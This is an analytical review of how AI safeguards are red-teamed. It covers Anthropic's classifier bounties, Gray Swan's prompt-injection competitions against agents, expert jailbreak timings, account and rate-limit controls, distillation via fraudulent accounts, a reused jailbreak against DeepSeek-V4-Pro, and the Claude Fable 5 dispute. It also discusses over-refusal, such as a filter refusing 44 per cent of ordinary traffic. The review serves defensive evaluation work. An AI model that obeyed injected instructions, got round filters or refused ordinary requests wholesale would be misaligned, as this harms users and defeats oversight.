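Many of the high-scoring reports exploited the grading rather than the filters, so the scores probably overstate how much harmful information got out. One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues excluded it because a software fault had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. Excluding it was reasonable in a test of the filter, but an attacker on a live service would have benefited from the same fault.

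The published figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues counted the blocks of time in which each person used the system, then calibrated the total against participants' own reports. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that self-reporting may have inflated the estimate.

The result's biggest weakness is that the tested system would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a version aimed at chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but those attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the defence.

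### The seven-day public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count seems to leave out anyone who did not pass the first question, since 339 people also passed it.

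Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have announced that nobody had passed. The results don't show whether the four succeeded because the prize drew in more effort or because they had more time.

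All four participants who finished got detailed replies to all eight questions, so whether a jailbreak was universal matters less to someone who wants those particular answers.

Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker without expertise would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could retrain them and investigate people who repeatedly trigger them. The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, but most participants ran it again, and correcting its errors would have changed only 0.26 per cent of results.

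The difference between one success in 3,700 hours and none in 4,720 could easily be luck. If a universal jailbreak turned up once per 3,700 hours on average, there would still be a 28 per cent chance of finding none in 4,720.

### The successor system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the defence in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first is a newer implementation of the original design. The second replaces the separate filters with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the reply together with the request. The third screens everything with an exchange classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious cases to a better one. The fourth, the production version, uses a probe for the first stage. A probe is a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and needs almost no compute.

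Participants again had eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. An attack is universal if it does this for all eight.

| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Relative running cost |
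|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

Costs have fallen sharply and refusals are now rare, but the evidence on robustness is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues rank the production version first because participants found 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the original design. But the production version's rate comes from a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the original rate, participants would have found about 3.7 on average, with a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer versions combined. Participants found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate.

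The rules also changed between campaigns. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, cut the rewards for less universal attacks, replaced four of the questions and stopped charging queries against a participant's credits. Smaller rewards for partial successes could lead people to report fewer of them. Free queries could encourage people to send more, which would lower the rate per thousand queries even if the defence were no better.

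Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the longest minimum discovery time of the four. But that minimum comes from a single discovery, whereas the minimum for the original design is the fastest of 13.

The best reason for caution about bounties is that participants can miss jailbreaks that other testers find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but according to a footnote in the same paper, expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

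### Gray Swan's agent competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. The largest with published results ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for prizes worth $171,800. Their goals included getting agents to leak private records and make forbidden purchases. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw its responses immediately. An automated judge scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts.

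More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent. The paper's "100% policy violation rate" means only that participants got every model to commit every type of forbidden behaviour at least once. Counted by user session rather than by attempt, the average success rate was 12.7 per cent. It was 27.1 per cent when the attack was hidden in material the agent read and 5.7 per cent when the participant addressed the agent directly.

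Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Most models broke the rules in nearly all 44 workplaces within 10 to 100 queries. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were the most likely to work on others, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks carry over to another model.

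Attacks that transfer between models make the rankings harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models, and the paper acknowledges that this may have inflated the attack success rate against o3.

A second competition, held over three weeks in late 2025, also required that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, so 3.2 per cent of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 per cent of submissions.

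The overall rate per attempt was almost the same as in the first competition, but that does not show that agents had stopped improving, because the models, tasks and rules for success were all different.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had no similar advantage in skill or effort. A few participants produced a large share of the successes, and successes kept accumulating at a steady rate until the end, so more time or better attackers would probably have produced more.

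CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which had beaten robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore overestimate its robustness.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, also describes a three-week public bounty on prompt injection against production agents. Its results should be more relevant to real products because the bounty tested software that customers use rather than a simulation.

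### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The best-known figures come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, which compares two leading models released six months apart. On requests for help with biological misuse, the experts took 10 minutes to break one model and more than 7 hours to break the other, a roughly 40-fold difference.

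The times measure how long an expert worked to produce an attack that makes the model comply with a large share of the harmful requests. They do not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. The work also differed between the two models, since the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness in the first but had to develop a new attack for the second. With only one time per model, we cannot tell how much another expert's time would have differed.

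The 40-fold difference is not typical of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute found that some recent models still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that protection was usually much weaker outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute described one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers had concentrated their effort on a narrow set of requests.

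Figures from 2026 mostly concern cyber attacks. According to The Decoder, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the safeguards before those updates.

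Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's documentation that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its launch in July 2026, some within hours. The testers had extensive grey-box access, which ordinary users lack. FAR.AI's expert-guided search, which used only fixed attacks, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that month. The two results are compatible, but someone who saw only FAR.AI's would have had a much more favourable view of the model.

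### When a failure to break a system is informative

Thousands of hours without a success are less reassuring than they seem when compared with an expert's seven hours, because hours from different people do not simply add up. Active participants spent an average of about 26 hours each on the private bounty and about 11 on the public challenge. In the later tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the four universal jailbreaks for the original design took an average of 27 hours each by their finders' own estimates, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100. If an attack needs 100 hours of continuous work by one person, 200 people who each give up after 20 hours will spend 4,000 hours and find nothing.

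Prizes affect who takes part and when they stop. Anthropic's private bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour, less than most security professionals earn, although the chance of a large reward may have attracted some of them. It also paid for answers with only half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to improve an attack once it reached that level. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

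Participants' failure to break a defence is more informative when the contest gives them generous conditions. If they know the design, get feedback on every attempt and can't lose their accounts, outsiders without those advantages should find the task even harder. Hiding the model's name, as Gray Swan does, makes comparisons between models fairer but stops participants from using what they already know about a particular model. If the developer changes the defence during a contest, participants' failure to break it by the end may mean only that nobody had time to attack the latest version.

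The number of failed attempts is a poor guide to a system's security unless we know who made them. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison discussed a case in which all 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. Willison (2026) accepted that training had made such attacks much harder, but still advised against using an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. By the rule of three, this result would put the success rate below 0.05 per cent for attempts of the same kind, but that limit would not apply to a better attacker.

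Red-teamers' failure to break a system is most informative when the same people, under the same rules, have broken a comparable one. That success shows they had enough skill, time and motivation, which makes the defence a more likely explanation for the failure. A failure by the UK AI Security Institute's experts would therefore be stronger evidence than a failure by entrants in a large public contest. In the two years the Institute's report covers, its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

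## What attackers can and cannot do against deployed systems

Red-teamers usually work with the provider's permission and don't risk losing their accounts. Ordinary attackers have to get an account, keep it, and work with only what the service shows them. Providers can restrict the feedback attackers get, how many queries and accounts they can use, which models they can reach, and how long a successful attack keeps working. Providers have published many of their rules, but much less evidence of how well those rules stop attackers.

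### Hidden scores and reasoning

Hiding a model's scores and reasoning gives an attacker less feedback from each query. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers cannot get token probabilities, the scores for each possible next word, when a model's reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason before they answer, so they never return these scores. Customers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Luna and some other models, which lifts the restriction. OpenAI also hides the tokens a model uses in reasoning, though it charges for them, and customers cannot read any reasoning that their software carries from one request to the next.

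In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used token probabilities to reconstruct the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They told OpenAI and Google before publishing, and both companies reduced the feedback their services gave to make the attack harder. The changes were meant to protect the models' parameters from theft, but jailbreakers can also use token probabilities.

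Google later widened access to token probabilities and then withdrew it. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google had added them to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer reported that they had suddenly stopped working on two Gemini models already in service. Another customer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a fault, and was told that Google had intended it for all its version 3 models. The reply gave no reason, so Google may have had motives other than security.

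The best evidence that hiding logits hinders attackers comes from experiments by Kaneko and Baldwin, in which attacks needed about ten times as many queries without logits as with them. Reasoning may be harder to hide, because an attacker can try to get the model to repeat it in an ordinary answer. Anthropic caught two companies trying this with Claude in early 2026, but did not say how closely the output matched Claude's real reasoning.

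### Limits on queries, accounts and models

A rate limit caps how much one account can send in a given time, which slows an attack but doesn't limit the total number of queries. If a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day, an attack of 256,000 queries, the number GCG makes, would take one account more than eight months, but 256 accounts could finish it in a day. Providers can also set separate limits for the most informative kind of query. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Google customer complained of reaching a daily cap on requests for token probabilities after three calls.

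The threat of account closure restricts queries that look harmful much more than other queries. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk and warns any organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI withdraws the organisation's access to the model. As a milder step, it can delay replies to a suspicious user until extra checks are complete. This delay should prevent leaks like the one in Anthropic's bounty, where participants received part of a reply after the filter had flagged it.

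Many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's app. The app's developer can label each user's requests with a code, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole app. These codes are optional. OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a ban's effectiveness depends on the app's sign-up checks. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes similar rules for suspected hacking. OpenAI can temporarily cut off a single user, after human review and warnings, or an entire organisation that does not label its users.

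The threat of account closure should matter most for attacks that trigger filters many times. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) found that an automated attack could get past Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters using only feedback on whether each query was flagged. The attack took 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively, on accounts exempt from bans. The researchers advise providers to monitor large batches of queries as well as judging each exchange separately.

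Providers need stored records for that kind of monitoring. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it keeps customers' Claude Fable 5 data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, and admits that this has hurt its dealings with customers. OpenAI lets some organisations opt out of data storage and applies extra checks to their individual requests.

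Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person has to show a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. But OpenAI requires this only for certain products and models, and people who fail can keep the access they already had. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for a few uses. Neither document includes figures on how many attackers the checks have stopped.

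Providers can also keep their least restricted models away from the public. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through its Daybreak programme, which has two tiers above standard access. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some models refuse less often. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which also gives access to specialised cybersecurity models. The most capable of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. The reduced refusals are off until an approved user turns them on, and customers may not resell their access or pass it on.

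An outsider then has to jailbreak the public model, deceive the people who approve applications, or gain access through an approved organisation. The ban on resale addresses a weakness, because resellers supplied the accounts for the largest known campaigns against Anthropic.

### Attackers with thousands of accounts

Per-account limits do not cap the total access of an organised group that can keep opening new accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 700 per account. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

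Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which resell access from large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. New accounts replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

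Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods and synchronised their requests, and many sent variations of the same prompt. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic said it had built tools to find coordinated accounts and had strengthened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters exploited most often.

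If Anthropic's next accusation is correct, these measures did not prevent a larger campaign soon afterwards. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send, so a rate limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped ordinary customers. The traffic was probably uneven, though, and some accounts may have sent far more.

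These are accusations by a competitor, and Anthropic used the February findings to argue for US controls on chip exports. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. The accusations have some support from OpenAI, which told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

The distillation campaigns show that an organised group can obtain tens of thousands of accounts, but not that it could keep enough of them open during a long attack on safety filters. Most distillation requests look harmless individually, so a filter has little to flag. Someone developing a jailbreak sends requests that the filter is designed to catch, and would probably lose accounts faster.

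### Open weights

None of these limits applies to a model that attackers can run themselves. When a developer releases a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and send it unlimited queries. They also get white-box access, and no provider can close their account or read their logs. Any filters that the developer runs on its own service don't apply to downloaded copies.

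Attackers can also use open models to prepare transfer attacks on closed ones, which leaves the commercial service with very few queries to examine. These attacks depend on how similar the two models are, so a model distilled from Claude might be a better stand-in for it than an unrelated model. However, Anthropic has not accused any of the companies of wanting a distilled model for that purpose.

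Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to develop a new attack. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, in fields including biological weapons, cyber attacks and terrorism. The testers then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked in every case without any changes.

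| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | What the attacker has to control | Attacker's time | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The user's message | None | 0 |
| Public jailbreak for the earlier model | The user's message | About 15 minutes | 100 |
| First new jailbreak | The user's message and the system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6 |
| Second new jailbreak | Both of these, and the start of the model's reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6 |

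The times are for experienced testers. Struppek and colleagues claim that low-skilled attackers could do the same, which is most convincing for the public jailbreak because attackers only have to copy it. They also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

Struppek and colleagues stress that a developer cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But they ran their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter or blocked the known text. The old jailbreak still worked because DeepSeek had not fixed the weakness in the new model or used its control of the service to stop the attack.

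### How real attackers behave

Most attackers use the easiest method that works. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues drew on industry case studies to argue that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated algorithms. They called for threat models that account for what an attack costs the attacker.

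The incidents of 2026 fit this view. The distillation campaigns relied on money and fraudulent accounts, and the jailbreak that worked against DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already public. But the view may soon be out of date. Sophisticated attacks are expensive mainly because a skilled person has to design them, and AI agents can now do much of that work. Attackers also have no reason to try harder methods while simple ones work, so their current methods are a poor guide to what they would do against a stronger defence.

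Incident reports give a partial picture of real attacks because providers can report only what they detect. An attacker who gets a few harmful answers from one account and then stops may never appear in a report, and misuse of a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer. Reports also omit people who gave up at an identity check or lost their accounts after a few attempts, though these cases would show a limit working. Anthropic's figures on distillation are totals for the campaigns it discovered and don't count attempts it blocked early, so nobody can use figures like these to calculate attackers' success rate.

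Companies also choose which incidents to publish and how to describe them. Outsiders can rarely check the evidence, because it consists of private logs and payment records.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of two leading models for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards.

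Within days, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Because of a separate finding by Amazon researchers, the government used export controls on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

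In its statement that day, Anthropic said the government's letter had not explained the security concern in detail. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to check a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw a product over such a narrow finding, nearly all new releases would stop.

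Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) gave a fuller account. It named Amazon as the source and added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had checked whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

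This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. Finding easy flaws does not show the most a method can do, and someone using the same method on harder code might have got more from Fable 5 than from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not described any attempt to push the method further.

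The government's reasons are harder to assess because it made few of them public. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, Amazon's discovery reportedly prompted the order, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that officials had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. There was a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from the same abilities. A small gap in those safeguards could indicate larger ones. That possibility would justify urgent testing, but it is less clear that it justified cutting off every user before the tests were done.

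Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only the reported method, so it does not show how well the filter would resist an attacker who adapted the method to it. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The patch took less than three weeks, which no developer could have managed for weights that people had already downloaded. Both companies and independent testers continued to look for broader attacks, and in July FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 using fixed attacks.

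### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. Software companies have a common scale for rating vulnerabilities, but AI companies have none for jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After Fable 5 returned, it published an early version for cyber attacks, with five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

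The level depends on the sum of four scores:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives attackers abilities that existing tools do not |
| Breadth | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | It is public or easy to find |

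If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, so the same jailbreak can be serious one year and trivial later. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored highly, but it would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it is a poor measure of the total danger, because if another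 company released an equally capable model with no safeguards, the score for a jailbreak of Fable 5 could fall to zero even though attackers had become more dangerous.

The scale would not have settled the June dispute. On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain from Amazon's finding was zero, which would make it CJS-0, because the other three criteria count only if that gain is above zero. An official who suspected that the same method could do more would have scored it higher. Anthropic's own list of risky activities puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5's filters are supposed to block, yet Anthropic described the Amazon case, which included a demonstration of an exploit, as borderline and routine defensive work. A request can fall into a forbidden category and still give an attacker nothing new, so a developer and a government could agree on every fact and still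 disagree about whether the safeguard had failed, and the draft does not say who would decide.

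## How adaptive evaluations are designed and reported

Outsiders learn how well a safeguard works mainly from tests that its developer ran or paid for. Readers need to know what a good test involves to judge these tests. Most of the rules for good tests come from work on image classifiers.

### Rules from image research

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common mistakes in testing defences. They included each item because they knew of several evaluations whose faults it would have revealed.

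Many of the checks test the attack rather than the defence. A badly tuned attack can fail even against a weak defence, so an attack's failure is evidence for a defence only if the attack works properly.

| What the tester should find | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|
| An attack with many steps does more damage than one with a single step | The gradients are misleading the attack |
| Larger alterations succeed more often, eventually every time | The attack is faulty, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture |
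| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The tester stopped the attack too early |
| An attack with gradients beats one without them | The defence hides harmful alterations instead of removing them |
| The attack defeats an undefended model and defences that others have already broken | The attack is too weak to reveal anything |

Carlini and colleagues also advise testers to combine attacks picture by picture. Robust accuracy should be

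mean over pictures ( min over attacks f(a(x)) ),

where f(a(x)) is 1 if the classifier still labels picture x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one attack fools 30 pictures out of 100 and a second attack fools a different 30. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70 per cent, but an attacker who can try both leaves only 40 per cent.

Carlini and Wagner see no justification for testing a defence against attackers who don't know it exists. They included such attackers in their 2017 tests of detectors only to show that some detectors failed even against them. They later regretted not making this clear, and asked others not to cite their paper to justify such tests.

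An attacker who claims to have broken a defence must stay within the threat model that its inventors stated. An attack outside that threat model may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't refute the inventors' claim.

No checklist can guarantee a good test. Carlini and colleagues begin theirs by telling readers not to follow it mindlessly. They warn that a useless defence could pass every check, and that some of the strongest defences of the time failed at least one.

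### Later additions

Researchers who proposed defences continued to publish weak tests after 2019, even though most now tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that earlier papers were partly to blame, because they had shown only the attack that finally worked, which researchers could copy without learning the reasoning behind it. Their 2020 paper therefore describes their first guesses about each defence and how they arrived at an attack.

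"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" advises testers to begin with the simplest attack on the whole defence and add complexity only if it fails, because it is easier to see why a simple attack failed. If a defence has many parts, one or two often provide most of the protection, and the tester can concentrate on those.

Some attacks had failed because they were designed to maximise the wrong score. An attack program tries to raise a score, so a higher score should always mean a stronger attack. Suppose an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector, and the program adds up how well it fools each. It can keep raising the total by fooling the classifier more convincingly while the detector still catches every picture, and a longer search will not fix this.

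Adaptive defences needed further rules because standard attack programs are designed for models that stay the same. For this reason, RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, excludes models that optimise anything during inference. Croce and colleagues recommend comparing an adaptive defence with its underlying static model under two black-box attacks, one that uses the model's scores and one that uses only its labels. Without this comparison, researchers may credit adaptation with robustness that the static model already had.

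They also recommend transferring attacks from the static model, including altered pictures that didn't quite fool it, since these may still fool the adapted one. For random defences, the tester should average over many runs or fix the random numbers at each step. An attack designed for the defence should do more damage than a general one. The inventors of two of the nine defences they re-tested had reported the opposite, which suggests a fault in the designed attack. The later adaptive test of Progent, the system that checks an agent's actions, had the same warning sign.

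Nasr and colleagues drew four lessons from breaking twelve language model defences. The first is that testing against a small, fixed set of attacks is misleading, because developers often use the same kinds of attack to design the defence. In most machine learning, a model that has learned only the familiar cases is still partly useful, but in security attackers will look for the cases it hasn't learned.

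Their second lesson is that automated attacks can break a defence but cannot prove it secure, so developers shouldn't treat any particular attack program as a target to beat. The third is that people still find attacks that programs miss. They advise companies to tell human testers how the defence works, and people who design defences to spend time attacking their own by hand.

The fourth lesson is that automated judges are unreliable, partly because attackers can fool them like any other model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe an extreme case in which a defence filters replies with the same model that judges the test. The defence blocks everything the judge would count as harmful, so it gets a perfect score however many harmful replies the model misses.

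### The order of an evaluation

These rules suggest an order for testing a complete system:

1. State the threat model before seeing any results. A tester who writes it afterwards can exclude whichever attack succeeded.
2. Attack the system without its defences. If the attack fails there, it cannot show whether a defence helps.
3. Test each component separately, then all of them together, to find out which ones contribute.
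4. Let people who know the design try to defeat it. They should include outsiders, because inventors can easily mistake an error in their attack for a strength in their defence.
5. Vary the attacker's budget and report success at several points, since rankings can change with the number of attempts.
6. Check the judge by hand, including some of the attacks it recorded as failures. Nasr and colleagues checked every recorded success, which removes false successes but cannot find real ones that the judge missed.
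7. Measure the harm to ordinary use with exactly the same settings. A system that refuses everything will resist every jailbreak. If the tester uses strict settings for attacks and lenient ones for ordinary requests, the two results describe a system that nobody can have.

Carlini and colleagues note that even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and do little damage. For defences that refuse suspicious inputs, they suggest plotting results at many thresholds, so that readers can choose their own balance between stopping attacks and accepting ordinary inputs.

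### Which layer stopped the attack

A test of a whole system doesn't show which layer stopped an attack. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the work of a guardrail, in this case a filter in front of a model, from the model's own refusals. When the filter blocks a request, the system returns a fixed sentence and the model never sees the request. Zhang and colleagues could therefore count the filter's blocks by searching for that sentence, and use a judge to count the model's refusals among the remaining replies. The filter's share of the refusals is

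blocks / (blocks + model's refusals).

They calculated this for WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests per test.

| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text accompanying an image that contained the request | 0 | All the refusals | 0 |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45 |
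| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99 |

Someone who published only total refusals could describe all three tests in the same words.

The last case cannot happen in a deployed system, because a defender who already had the plain request would have no disguise to see through. It happens in tests because the benchmark stores the plain request, and the published code for one defence has a single prompt field, which it passes to every stage. Anyone who copies that code faithfully can give the defence the plain request by accident. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in four other published test programs. ECSO, a defence that rechecks replies using a written description of the image, had appeared to reduce attack success by up to 63 percentage points. When it received only what an attacker would send, the reduction was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

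The first case can happen in real use. WildGuard cannot read images, so it blocked none, harmful or harmless. A model that refuses most harmful requests by itself can hide this gap. When InternVL3-8B received the requests as images behind a text-only filter, the model itself refused 91 out of 100. With a filter that could read images, all 100 were refused, 99 of them by the filter. The two systems therefore looked almost equally safe. The difference became obvious with Pixtral-12B, which usually answers such requests. Attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time without a filter, 59 and 61 per cent with two text-only filters, and 2 per cent with the filter that could read images.

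Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter's share of refusals doesn't show how much harm it prevents. The filter acts first, so its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests by itself. A developer adds a filter that blocks 80, and the model refuses 12 of the other 20. The filter's share of refusals is 87 per cent (80 of 92), but it has reduced the number of harmful answers only from 10 to 8. A tester can see this only by also testing the model without the filter.

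### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a developer's adaptive tests on its own model. The attacker hides instructions in outside data that Gemini retrieves for a user, to make the model mishandle the user's data or permissions. Google DeepMind first tested the model without defences, then tested eight defences against both fixed attacks and attacks that adapted to the defence, and counted the queries.

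A developer can use both kinds of attack to check whether a defence works in general or only against existing attacks.
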